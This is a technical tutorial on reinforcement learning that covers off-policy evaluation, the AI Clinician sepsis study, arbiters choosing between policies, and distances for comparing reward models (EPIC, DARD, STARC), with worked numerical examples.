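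0.5 × 2 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) × (−4) + 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 14

All three parts are positive, so they don't cancel each other as some of the errors did in LSTD-Tournament's calculation. The second term subtracts 3.5, so the wrong values score 10.5 and lose to the correct values, which score 0.

The subtraction matters when no candidate is exactly right. Even the best candidate then has some Bellman error, and comparing it with a very inaccurate one can make the first term large. But the first term grows in proportion to the size of h, while the second grows with its square, so a very inaccurate competitor does little harm to a good candidate's score.

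PBV's main condition, coercivity, requires that the average of h × [h − γh(s′, π)] not vanish when the differences are large. This holds automatically if the target policy collected the data and its state distribution is stable. It can fail when coverage is poor. For example, if the log has no instance of the agent going left at B, PBV can't detect the critic described earlier that values both enter and left at 500.

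When coercivity holds, candidates can be nearly identical without weakening the guarantee. A second version, importance-weighted PBV, removes the need for coercivity by reweighting the logged data with occupancy ratios, but it depends on good estimates of those ratios. Van der Laan and colleagues provide a similar tournament for choosing among the ratio estimates.

They tested the methods on the simulated robot Hopper and on part of Deep OPE. The table shows each method's average absolute error in estimating policy value with 3,200 held-out steps. Hopper errors are in units of return, while Deep OPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies.

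| Selection method | Hopper, main test | Hopper, poor coverage | Deep OPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Importance-weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

PBV clearly did better on Hopper, but the three tournament methods performed almost equally well on Deep OPE. Importance weighting helped most in separate tests where about one in ten logged episodes came from the target policy. It had the lowest average error in those tests at every sample size shown.

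The Deep OPE errors are large in absolute terms. An average error of 0.6 means the chosen estimate typically missed the true value by more than half the gap between the best and worst policies. A tournament can only choose among its candidate estimates, and all 60 in each test came from FQE. Errors of this size could easily put two policies in the wrong order unless the errors are similar for both.

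### The AI Clinician and sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used hospital records to learn a policy for choosing both doses. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. The policy chose a combination every four hours, and the reward depended on survival.

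They estimated the value of the doctors' policy by temporal-difference learning on the recorded actions, as in Sarsa. They used policy iteration for the learned policy, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and switches to its highest-valued actions. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* and *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning* use the same two methods.

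Comparing the resulting Q-values directly would favour the learned policy because of maximisation bias. With 25 equally good dose combinations and independent normal errors, its estimate would be about two standard errors too high on average.

Komorowski and colleagues therefore also evaluated the learned policy with weighted importance sampling. They built 500 models and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. A lower bound guards against noise in a single estimate, but it protects less when we choose the highest of 500. If the candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the highest estimate would average about three standard errors above the true value, and even its 95 per cent lower bound would usually be too high. The candidates share records, which makes their errors less independent and reduces this effect.

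The selected policy was then tested on a separate database covering many other hospitals. Its estimated value was again higher than that of the doctors' policy, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Testing on new records guards against the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't show that giving the recommended doses saved lives. Patients who were harder to treat may have received unusual doses because they were already more likely to die.

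Importance sampling can also give a dangerous policy a high value estimate. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 20 are critical. Doctors treat half of the mild cases and all of the critical ones. All of the mild patients and half of the critical ones survive, so the survival rate under the doctors' care is 90 per cent.

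A policy that never treats anyone matches only the 40 untreated mild patients, all of whom survived, so weighted importance sampling estimates its survival rate at 100 per cent. If every untreated critical patient would die, the true rate is 80 per cent. The average weight is 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that a fifth of the cases are missing, but the weighted estimate alone does not reveal this. The same paper cites earlier research arguing that every OPE method is unreliable for sepsis and that even advanced ones may fail to distinguish obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

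In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined what the AI Clinician would prescribe for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. The original team responded to commentary on the study that year with a fuller account of its methods. The dispute did not produce an accepted way to evaluate such policies. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described evaluation as a severe challenge for learned sepsis policies and proposed a new reward and another OPE method.

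In 2022, Festor and colleagues, including members of the original team, tested the AI Clinician's safety instead of its estimated value. They defined four hazardous treatment scenarios and checked its recommendations against patient records. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three scenarios, and the fourth showed no statistically significant difference. Retraining it with a reward that penalised such decisions made it safer still. This kind of check can rule out some dangerous policies without an OPE estimate, but it can't show whether more patients would survive.

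## Choosing which policy acts in each state

The policy with the highest overall value may still be worse than another policy in some states. For example, a rule policy may start up a heating system well, while a learned policy saves more energy once the building is warm. An arbiter is a controller that chooses between such policies in each state, usually by comparing their Q-values. It can achieve a higher return than either policy alone, but it can do worse than both if the Q-values don't match the returns that actually follow each choice.

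### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose we have the Q-functions of several fixed policies, π₁ to πₙ. In each state, the arbiter looks at every action's Q-value under every policy and takes the action with the highest one:

π(s) = the action a that maximises Q_max(s, a), where Q_max(s, a) = max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a)

One rule is to take, in each state, the action with the highest Q-value under any of the available policies. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) proved that this rule does at least as well as every one of those policies from every state, a result they call generalised policy improvement. With only one policy π, it becomes the standard result that always taking the action with the highest Q^π never does worse than π.

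The proof adds the arbiter's decisions one at a time. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, the arbiter chooses the next action, and we value everything after that using Q_max. The total is:

r(s, a) + γ E[Q_max(s′, π(s′))]

Suppose the arbiter π chooses only the action in s′, and the policy with the highest Q-value for that action then takes over. The expected return from taking a in s is r(s, a) + γ E[Q_max(s′, π(s′))]. Because the arbiter picks the action with the highest Q_max, this return is at least r(s, a) + γ E[Q^πᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))] for every policy πᵢ, which equals Q^πᵢ(s, a) by the Bellman equation. The return is therefore at least Q_max(s, a), the highest of these Q-values. Letting the arbiter make more decisions before a policy takes over never lowers the return. In the limit, the arbiter makes every decision and the return is Q^π(s, a), so Q^π(s, a) ≥ Q_max(s, a).

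The arbiter can also earn a higher return than every policy it chooses from. In the two-state example, suppose going left in B leads to a third state, C, where the agent can take a reward of 14 or 10. The learned policy enters, goes left and takes the 10. The rule policy exits for 6 and would go right in B, but it would take the 14 in C. The arbiter enters because the learned policy's Q-value for entering is 10, goes left, and takes the 14. The highest Q-value at A was 10, so Q_max underestimated the arbiter's return of 14. Barreto and colleagues point out that Q_max is generally not the value of any particular policy.

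The arbiter may still miss the best plan. Suppose both policies exit at A. The learned policy would go left in B but collect nothing in C, and the rule policy would go right in B but collect the 14 in C. Entering has a Q-value of 0 under both policies, so the arbiter exits for 6. To find the plan that earns 14, we have to calculate the arbiter's own Q-values, because the arbiter would go left in B and collect the 14 in C.

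A simpler arbiter compares the state values V^πᵢ(s) and follows the policy with the highest value. By the same argument, it does at least as well as each πᵢ. It suits tasks with continuous actions because it doesn't have to search over all the actions.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof depends on several conditions:

- All the Q-values use the same reward, discount and environment.
- The policies are fixed, and the state includes any internal memory they use.
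- The values are accurate wherever the arbiter goes, including states that neither policy would reach alone.
- The arbiter uses the same selection rule in every later state.

Barreto and colleagues started with policies trained for different rewards, so they first had to re-evaluate each policy under a common reward. Their method predicts the components of the reward separately. For example, a critic for a heating system might predict that a policy will use 30 units of energy and cause 5 units of discomfort. If the penalty is 1 per unit of energy and 2 per unit of discomfort, the value is −40. If the discomfort penalty rises to 4, the value becomes −50, which can be calculated without retraining the critic. This works only if the new reward is a weighted sum of the same components.

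Estimated values are never exact. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the arbiter's Q-value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best policy. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is:

2 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

The loss is this large because small mistakes can accumulate. If one estimate is 0.1 too high and another is 0.1 too low, the arbiter can choose an option that is worse by 0.2. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, losing 0.2 at every step adds up to 20, which is a fifth of the value in a task worth 100.

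This is a worst case, and an arbiter cannot make such a mistake when the true values differ by more than 0.2. But because the arbiter picks high estimates, errors don't simply average out. Barreto and colleagues warn that a single overestimated value may determine the action. Their algorithm keeps updating the estimates of whichever policy is chosen, which may correct such errors.

### When someone else can take control back

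In the original two-state example, the guarantee fails if a supervisor can hand control to the rule policy at B, because the arbiter then doesn't choose the action there. The Q-values must account for these takeovers, as in the earlier calculation where entering was worth 10(1 − p). They don't need to account for later switches by the arbiter itself, because with accurate values it only switches to an option at least as good.

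Blending two policies' actions raises a similar problem. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, combine a fixed controller with a learned policy:

executed action = (1 − λ) × controller's action + λ × learned policy's action

The weight λ rises as a group of critics agrees more about the learned policy's actions. The same action proposed by that policy has little effect on the executed action at λ = 0.1 and almost completely determines it at λ = 0.9, so a critic that doesn't receive λ as an input must value both cases the same. Cramer and colleagues supply λ to both the critic and the learned policy.

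A simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with a deliberately bad controller that always pushes left, illustrates the difference. Only the version that received λ as an input handled both fixed and changing weights. In a car-racing simulation, the full method failed less often during training than earlier methods with adaptive weights, and it did better on unfamiliar tracks. An arbiter subject to takeovers could likewise give its critic the current takeover probability as an input.

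### One critic that expects the switching

Separate critics predict what happens if each policy keeps control. Another approach trains one critic to predict what happens if the switching continues. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy to imitate human demonstrations and then freeze it. A second policy learns by reinforcement. In each state both propose an action, and the agent executes the one to which the critic assigns the higher value. The critic's target makes the same choice at the next state:

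Target: r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), where a′ is one of the two policies' proposals

According to Hu and colleagues, this target assumes that the agent will keep picking the better of the two proposals at every later step. If both policies were fixed and the values exact, the critic would give the value of the best way to switch between them. In the first three-state example, it would value entering at 14, whereas the separate critics give 0 and 10. In the second, it would still miss the 14 because neither policy proposes entering. Taking the maximum also brings back some maximisation bias, but only about 0.56 standard deviations per step if the two proposals are equally good and the errors are independent and normal.

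In the hardest real-robot task, hanging a cloth on a hook, the method succeeded in 85 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 65 per cent for the imitation policy alone. In simulation, performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed the imitation policy's proposals from either the agent's choices or the critic's target. Removing them from the target reduced performance more, which suggests that the benefit came from better value estimates as well as better exploration.

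### Values that go stale

An arbiter that always picks the higher estimate can stop collecting the data it needs to correct its errors. Suppose the critic correctly values exiting at 6 but values entering at 4 instead of 10. The arbiter always exits, so the estimate of 4 never changes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Q-values stored in a table. Their "soft" version picks each proposal with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). With β = 1, the agent would enter in about 12 per cent of episodes. If the critic already values B correctly and the step size is 0.5, a single entry raises the estimate for entering from 4 to 7, and the arbiter then favours entering.

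In a neural network, an update for one action can change the estimates for others. Hu and colleagues found that the soft version did better when the policies received numerical measurements but wasn't essential when they received camera images.

Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, call this problem the "critic blind spot". In states where the fixed expert wins the comparison, the agent executes and records only the expert's actions, so collecting more data there doesn't help the critic evaluate the learned policy's actions. Its estimates for those actions depend on old data and on what the network infers from other states. The learned policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates, so in these states it relies on estimates that no recent data supports.

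The opposite error is also possible. Shen and Sloth (2025), in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the critic could overrate unfamiliar actions from the learned policy, so the agent rarely used the imitation policy. They changed the rule to compare the imitation policy's average value in states from the demonstrations with the learned policy's average value in states from the full record of training. On a simulated drawer-opening task with sparse rewards, this change alone raised the average reward from 683 to 2,475. On a bucket-loading task, it made little difference (76.5 compared with 71.7).

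These results come from only two training runs per task. The new rule compares averages over different sets of states, so it can select the imitation policy because the demonstrations visit easier states, even if the learned policy would do better in the current state. Shen and Sloth note that the rule may also keep selecting a bad imitation policy if the agent drifts away from the demonstrations.

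### The May 2026 benchmark

Berthelot, Preux and Akrour tested the blind spot in a benchmark published in May 2026. They compared five ways of learning with help from an expert, which was a hand-designed controller that the agent could consult in any state. One was imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning, with the expert in place of the imitation policy. Two others let the expert act first and then handed control to the learned policy, either within each episode or after an initial period of training. The fourth, residual learning, added a limited correction to the expert's action. The fifth was their own method, EDGE.

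All five were built on soft actor-critic and had the same number of tuning trials. The benchmark also included soft actor-critic without an expert. Each method trained for a million steps per task, with 100 random seeds on FourTank (controlling water levels with two pumps), GlassFurnace (controlling temperatures) and Plane3DCircle (flying an aircraft in a circle), and 50 on CheetahRun (making a simulated animal run). The learning methods' scores are the average return of the middle half of the runs over the last 200,000 steps.

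| Task | Expert alone | Learning without expert | Imitation bootstrapped | Residual | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourTank | 246 | 243.1 | 239.4 | 250.4 | 242.7 |
| GlassFurnace | 4,315 | 5,406 | 5,413 | 5,424 | 5,416 |
| Plane3DCircle | 4,766 | −6,099 | 9,536 | 3,211 | 9,409 |
| CheetahRun | 291 | 666.9 | 813.5 | 738.8 | 751.2 |

On FourTank, imitation bootstrapping scored slightly worse than learning without an expert, at 239.4 compared with 243.1. Berthelot and colleagues had predicted this direction from the blind spot, because a very good expert keeps winning the comparison. They tested the prediction with 50 seeds per method and got scores of 239.7 and 244.0 (one-sided p = 0.031).

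The evidence that the blind spot is a general problem is weak. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, and it did not recur on GlassFurnace, where imitation bootstrapping scored slightly higher than learning without the expert. Berthelot and colleagues responded by limiting their prediction to experts that achieve at least about 90 per cent of the return of learning alone. Only FourTank meets that condition, so the revised prediction still needs a test on new tasks.

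On Plane3DCircle, the same method scored more than 15,000 points higher than learning without the expert. The aircraft can crash, which ends the episode early, and the expert helps the agent survive long enough to learn. The expert scored less than half the maximum of 10,000, so the agent also learned to do much better than the expert. A gain of this size with a mediocre expert may justify a small loss with an excellent one.

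### A gate that keeps trying both policies

EDGE replaces the fixed choice with a random one. It scores each proposed action with several critics, subtracting a penalty when they disagree:

Score = lowest estimate − κ × (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

Probability that the expert acts = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d is the expert's score minus the learned policy's score

Suppose two critics value the expert's action at 10 and 12 and the learned policy's action at 9 and 15. With κ = 0.5, the expert scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the learned policy scores 9 − 3 = 6. With τ = 2, the expert then acts about 82 per cent of the time. Averaging the critics' values would have favoured the learned policy, 12 to 11. The learned policy still acts 18 per cent of the time, so the critics keep receiving new data about its actions. Its probability of acting can't fall to zero as long as the difference in scores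 stays bounded.

Berthelot and colleagues tested the gate's two parts separately on Plane3DCircle, with 300,000 training steps and 50 seeds. A version of EDGE that always took the action with the higher minimum estimate scored 2,293. Adding only the disagreement penalty raised the score to 5,468, and adding only the random choice raised it to 6,109. With both, the score was 6,230, so either change alone achieved most of the improvement. On FourTank, where the blind spot had appeared, the four versions differed by no more than the noise between seeds. After a million steps on Plane3DCircle, ordinary imitation bootstrapping scored slightly higher than EDGE. The gate is therefore a plausible remedy, but these results don't show that it generally produces a better final controller.

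EDGE's Q-values also have a different meaning, because its critics use the standard soft actor-critic target, which assumes that the learned policy chooses every later action. The expert's score therefore estimates the value of taking the expert's action once and then following the learned policy. This comparison can miss an advantage that depends on several expert actions in a row. In the original two-state example with the roles reversed, an expert that enters and goes left would look worse at A than a learned policy that exits, because the learned policy would go right in B.

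### Rapid switching under noise

An arbiter can also fail when both policies are good. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) gives the example of an agent on a line with targets at −1 and 1. One policy moves the agent to the left target and the other to the right, and the arbiter follows the policy with the higher state value. The values are equal at 0. Suppose the agent is at 0.02, but a measurement error of −0.3 makes it appear to be at −0.28. The arbiter chooses the left target, and 0.05 seconds later the agent is at about −0.02. If the next error is +0.3, the arbiter chooses the right target and the agent returns to 0.02. If the errors keep alternating like this, the agent may never reach either target.

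Each mistake causes almost no loss because the two values are nearly equal near 0, but the losses add up when the mistake is repeated, as in the loss bound above.

The proposed remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the arbiter keeps its chosen policy. De Priester and Sanfelice use a model of the system to set this period. After each switch, the arbiter simulates the chosen policy and finds the first moment when another policy's value would exceed that of the chosen policy by a set fraction. It waits until then, or until a maximum time if no such moment occurs. It then switches only if another policy has the highest value. In the example, a maximum of half a second and a threshold of 10 per cent stopped the rapid switching.

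The maximum time should be long enough for the agent to move further than the measurement error. With an error of 0.3 and a top speed of 1, the maximum time has to exceed 0.3 seconds. The threshold should exceed the change in value that noise can cause. If noise can change a value by 2 and a typical value is 40, the threshold should be above 2/40, or 5 per cent.

A fixed dwell time is simpler than an adaptive one but less reliable. In a test with four targets on a plane, an arbiter that always waited for the maximum time got trapped between regions from some starting points. The adaptive version reached a target from every starting point tested. Its formal guarantee requires each policy to reach its own target from anywhere, with a value that falls steadily as the distance from the target grows. Many learned policies don't meet these conditions, and the method also needs a good model of the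 system.

Dwell times are compatible with generalised policy improvement. If the values are exact and every switch is to a policy with an equal or higher state value, waiting between switches can't make the arbiter worse than the policy it chose first. Waiting also limits the effect of estimation errors. If the arbiter keeps each policy for at least k steps, each wrong choice can still lose up to 2ε in value, but these choices are at least k steps apart, so the maximum loss becomes 2ε/(1 − γᵏ). With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and k = 10, it falls from 20 to about 2.1. However, the arbiter also responds more slowly when it should switch.

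### Modules with different reward scales

Some systems combine policies with different goals. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. Each goal has its own module with its own reward, and a common method adds the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

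Suppose moving toward the food has a Q-value of 5 for the food module and −2 for the wolf module, while moving away has values of 1 and 0. The totals are 3 and 1, so the rabbit moves toward the food. If the wolf module's developer had multiplied all its rewards by 10, the totals would be −15 and 1, and the rabbit would move away, even though the wolf module would act the same on its own. In Simpkins and Isbell's experiment, multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 substantially lowered the rabbit's score.

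With three or more actions, no voting rule can simultaneously handle every set of modules, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives, be unaffected by each module's scale, and prevent any one module from always getting its way. Simpkins and Isbell cite this 2006 result by Bhat and colleagues, which is based on Arrow's impossibility theorem.

Simpkins and Isbell give the arbiter its own reward and train it to choose modules. The rabbit's arbiter receives 1 for finding food, 0.5 for surviving a step without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Someone still has to choose these values, which set how much food is worth compared with safety. The arbiter never compares the modules' Q-values, and changing their scale did not lower its score. Because the experiment measured success by the arbiter's reward, it isn't an even test of which method is better overall, but it does show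 that the arbiter is robust to scale.

When the agent adds the modules' Q-values, Sarsa modules work better than Q-learning modules because Sarsa values reflect the other modules' influence on later actions. Simpkins and Isbell's arbiter worked equally well with either kind because it learns from the results of choosing a module.

### Building and testing an arbiter

1. **Define the choice.** Write down the reward, discount, environment and horizon, and record who can take control later. If a rule policy has internal memory, include that memory in the state. Berthelot and colleagues did this for every method that used an expert.

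2. **Choose the type of critic.** For two fixed policies and a log that covers both, evaluate each policy separately with the same off-policy method. If one policy is still learning, or if the benefit depends on repeated switching, train one critic whose target uses the arbiter's own selection rule. If the policies have different goals, give the arbiter an overall reward.

3. **Check the values where the policies disagree.** Start simulated runs in those states and compare the returns with the predictions. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.1, a difference of less than 0.2 is not a reliable reason to switch, and the arbiter can keep the current policy.

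4. **Keep collecting data on both policies during training.** Record how often each one acts in each group of states and when the critic last received data on the losing policy's actions. In a dangerous task, do this in a simulator or limit it to states where a mistake is recoverable.

5. **Test for rapid switching.** Add realistic measurement noise and count the switches per episode. If a dwell time is necessary, allow an emergency override and include that override when estimating values.

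6. **Run the arbiter against each policy alone.** Use the same starting states and random events for all three, so that shared noise cancels. With accurate values and no takeovers, the arbiter's expected return should be at least the average, over the starting states, of the higher of the two policies' values. A clear shortfall means that the values are wrong or that a condition of the guarantee doesn't hold.

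7. **Test the version that will be deployed.** A learned policy that trained with an arbiter may do worse without it. In a simulated task where two agents carry a ball through a corridor, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the switching controller scored −81.6 on average but the learned policies alone scored −111.6. There were only five seeds, and the results varied widely. The gap disappeared when Zhang and colleagues also trained the learned policies to match the actions of the frozen imitation policies wherever the critics preferred those actions.

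8. **Repeat the tests with a worse rule policy and with faults.** Berthelot and colleagues changed their experts' settings, shifted their actions and added sensor noise. The method that scored highest on Plane3DCircle under normal conditions, which used the expert only at the start of training, collapsed when the expert was badly tuned. Residual learning had a much lower normal score but was the only method to keep a positive return when the faults appeared after training.

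## Comparing reward models

The comparisons so far used the same reward for both policies. When the rewards come from two different trained reward models, Q-values can differ even for the same policy in the same environment. The models may rank behaviours differently, or they may rank them the same way but assign different scores.

### Why raw scores don't match

Developers usually train a language model's reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer people preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

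P(first answer preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects this probability. Scores of 3 and 2 mean that people prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time, and so do scores of −7 and −8. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change how well the model fits the training data, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. So an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

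Reward models can also differ in scale. If a second model ranked the same two answers in the same order but with a gap of 2 instead of 1, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred would be 88 per cent instead of 73.

### A potential of 4

Tasks with several steps allow another kind of shift, called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward to:

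R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If we add up these rewards along a path, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero once an episode has ended. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to nothing. Every Q-value therefore changes by an amount that depends only on the state:

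Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In the two-state example, suppose state A has a potential of 4 and state B has 0. The table shows the learned policy's Q-values.

| State and action | Reward | Shaped reward | Q-value | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exit | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A, enter | 0 | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| B, left | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entering still beats exiting by 4, and the advantages don't change. But if one team valued the rule policy with the original reward and another valued the learned policy with the shaped reward, both would report a value of 6 at A, although the learned policy is better by 4.

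### When shaping cancels

Under the shaped reward, the rule policy is worth 2 at A and the learned policy is worth 6. The difference is still 4. For a fixed environment and discount, shaping lowers every policy's value from a given start by the same amount, so that amount cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this result to compare policies without recorded rewards. They observe an expert who is more likely to choose better actions. Many rewards could explain the expert's behaviour, but under their model of choice they differ only by shaping. The logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is one of these rewards, so it can be used in place of the true reward.

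Suppose such an expert enters 75 per cent of the time at A and goes left 92 per cent of the time at B, as their model predicts for a noise level of 4. Entering and going left earns ln 0.75 + ln 0.92, or about −0.37, and exiting earns ln 0.25, or about −1.39. The difference is about 1 unit of noise, which multiplied by the noise level gives about 4, the true difference. We can't infer the noise level from behaviour alone, but we don't need it to rank the policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise concludes that comparing policies doesn't require the exact reward if the environment and discount stay fixed.

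Shaping no longer cancels if the discount changes. Suppose B, rather than A, has the potential of 4. Entering then earns 4 and going left earns 6, which still add up to 10. If the discount becomes 0.5, this path is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the original reward, so exiting for 6 is better. Under the shaped reward, the path is worth 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, so entering looks better.

A change in the environment can have the same effect. Suppose there is no discounting, but entering now reaches B only half the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. The true value of entering is again 5. A reward model that takes only the state and action as input still gives 4 for entering, so the total is again 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. If it also takes the next state as input, it gives the 4 only when the agent reaches B, and the total is 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 5. A reward model that scores whole transitions can therefore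 keep its ranking of policies in a new environment when one that scores only states and actions can't.

### Subtracting a calibration policy's score

We can remove unknown shifts by choosing one policy as a reference, or calibration policy, and evaluating it with each reward model. We then subtract the reference policy's value from the value of every other policy at the same state. With the rule policy as the reference, the learned policy scores 10 − 6 = 4 under the original reward and 6 − 2 = 4 under the reward with the potential at A. For a language model, we can subtract the average score of a fixed model's answers to the same prompt.

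Subtraction doesn't correct the scale, and it can't fix the errors that come from using a reward with a new discount. In the example with a discount of 0.5, the learned policy would score 7 − 6 = 1 under the shaped reward and 5 − 6 = −1 under the original.

Solving that problem requires outside information about the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward of one reference policy in every state is enough to recover the exact reward in their setting. The simplest case is an action with a known reward. If we know that going right at B has a true reward of 0, then a model's reward of −4 for that action shows that the potential is 4. In medicine, past outcomes under standard care could supply the averages. The correction will be wrong if the assumed rewards are wrong.

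### EPIC

Developers often compare reward models by training a policy on each and observing its behavior. This is expensive, and a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward model. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis, et al., 2020) describes a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward model that correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. An agent trained on this reward model goes to A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst outcome.

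Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions directly:

1. Choose a broad distribution of states and actions.
2. Replace each transition's reward with a standard form that doesn't depend on shaping.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two models' standardised rewards over a sample of transitions.
4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

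The standard form of the reward for going from s to s′ is:

R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward on leaving s′) − (average reward on leaving s) − γ × (overall average reward)

The averages cover random actions and next states. Suppose the true reward is always 0, there are two equally likely states, X and Y, and γ = 0.9. Giving X a potential of 4 and Y a potential of 0 makes the reward for going from Y to X 3.6. The average reward is then −2.2 on leaving X, 1.8 on leaving Y, and −0.2 overall. The standard form of the Y-to-X reward is 3.6 − 1.98 − 1.8 + 0.18 = 0, so this removes the shaping.

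Correlation ignores scale, so EPIC gives a distance of 0 to rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiplier. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71 and opposite ones a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the return lost, as measured by one reward R, when an agent follows the optimal policy for the other:

Loss ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the rewards. K is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. The limit holds in untested environments, as long as the sample covers them, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, even a distance of 0.001 allows a loss of 160 times ‖R‖.

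### The dynamics-aware distance

EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model has no training data for these transitions, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) found that such scores can make EPIC ineffective.

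Unlike EPIC, Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment. It still removes shaping, and it predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC in simulations of navigation and a robot arm. However, it needs a good model of the environment and lacks EPIC's robustness to changes in how the environment works. One of its averages still includes some unrealistic transitions, and they don't prove any limit on the loss.

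Both distances become unreliable when the data contain few of the possible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid with 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 pairs of squares, but where an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. The paper proposes a distance with extra averaging terms to cope with such gaps.

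### STARC and the losses that EPIC misses

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss can be large even when the EPIC distance is small. This is because EPIC's limit on the loss depends on the size of the rewards, which may be far larger than anything the agent can influence.

Suppose a coin toss decides each next state, whatever the agent does. Two reward models both give 100 if the toss matches the previous one and −100 if it doesn't. One adds 1 when the agent presses a red button, and the other adds 1 when it presses a blue button. Their standardised rewards have a correlation of 0.99995, so the EPIC distance is only 0.005. Yet an agent trained on the second model always presses blue, so it gets none of the extra reward its choices could have earned under the first. Larger coin rewards can bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0, but the agent still gets none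 of that extra reward. DARD also gives 0.005, because every transition here is possible and equally likely.

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances that avoids this problem. It averages each action's reward over the possible next states, which removes the coin's effect. One version then represents each reward model by the advantages of its actions under a fixed reference policy, divides these advantages by their overall size, and measures the distance between the results. In the coin example, the two models' advantages are exact opposites, so the distance is 2, the maximum.

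We can do the same calculation for the two-state example, with the rule policy as the reference. A model that scores left at 10 gives advantages of −6 for entering and 10 for left, while a model that scores left at 3 gives −6 and 3. The other advantages are 0. After we divide each model's advantages by the square root of their sum of squares, the distance between the models is 0.56. Doubling all of either model's rewards would not change it. The second model's best policy exits, and under the first model its return is 4 below the best possible, where possible returns span a range of 10.

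Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance there is a constant U such that, whenever the second reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to that policy loses at most:

U × (highest return − lowest return) × distance

Returns are measured under the first reward. A matching lower bound has also been proved, so a large distance means that some switch would lose a lot.

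| Distance | Upper limit on the loss | Lower limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Relative to the size of the rewards, in any environment the sample covers | None |
| DARD | None proved | None |
| STARC | Relative to the range of possible returns, in one given environment | Same form as the upper limit |

EPIC can't have a lower bound that holds in all environments, because if the agent's actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return however much the rewards differ. DARD can also misleadingly assign a positive distance to rewards that differ only on impossible transitions.

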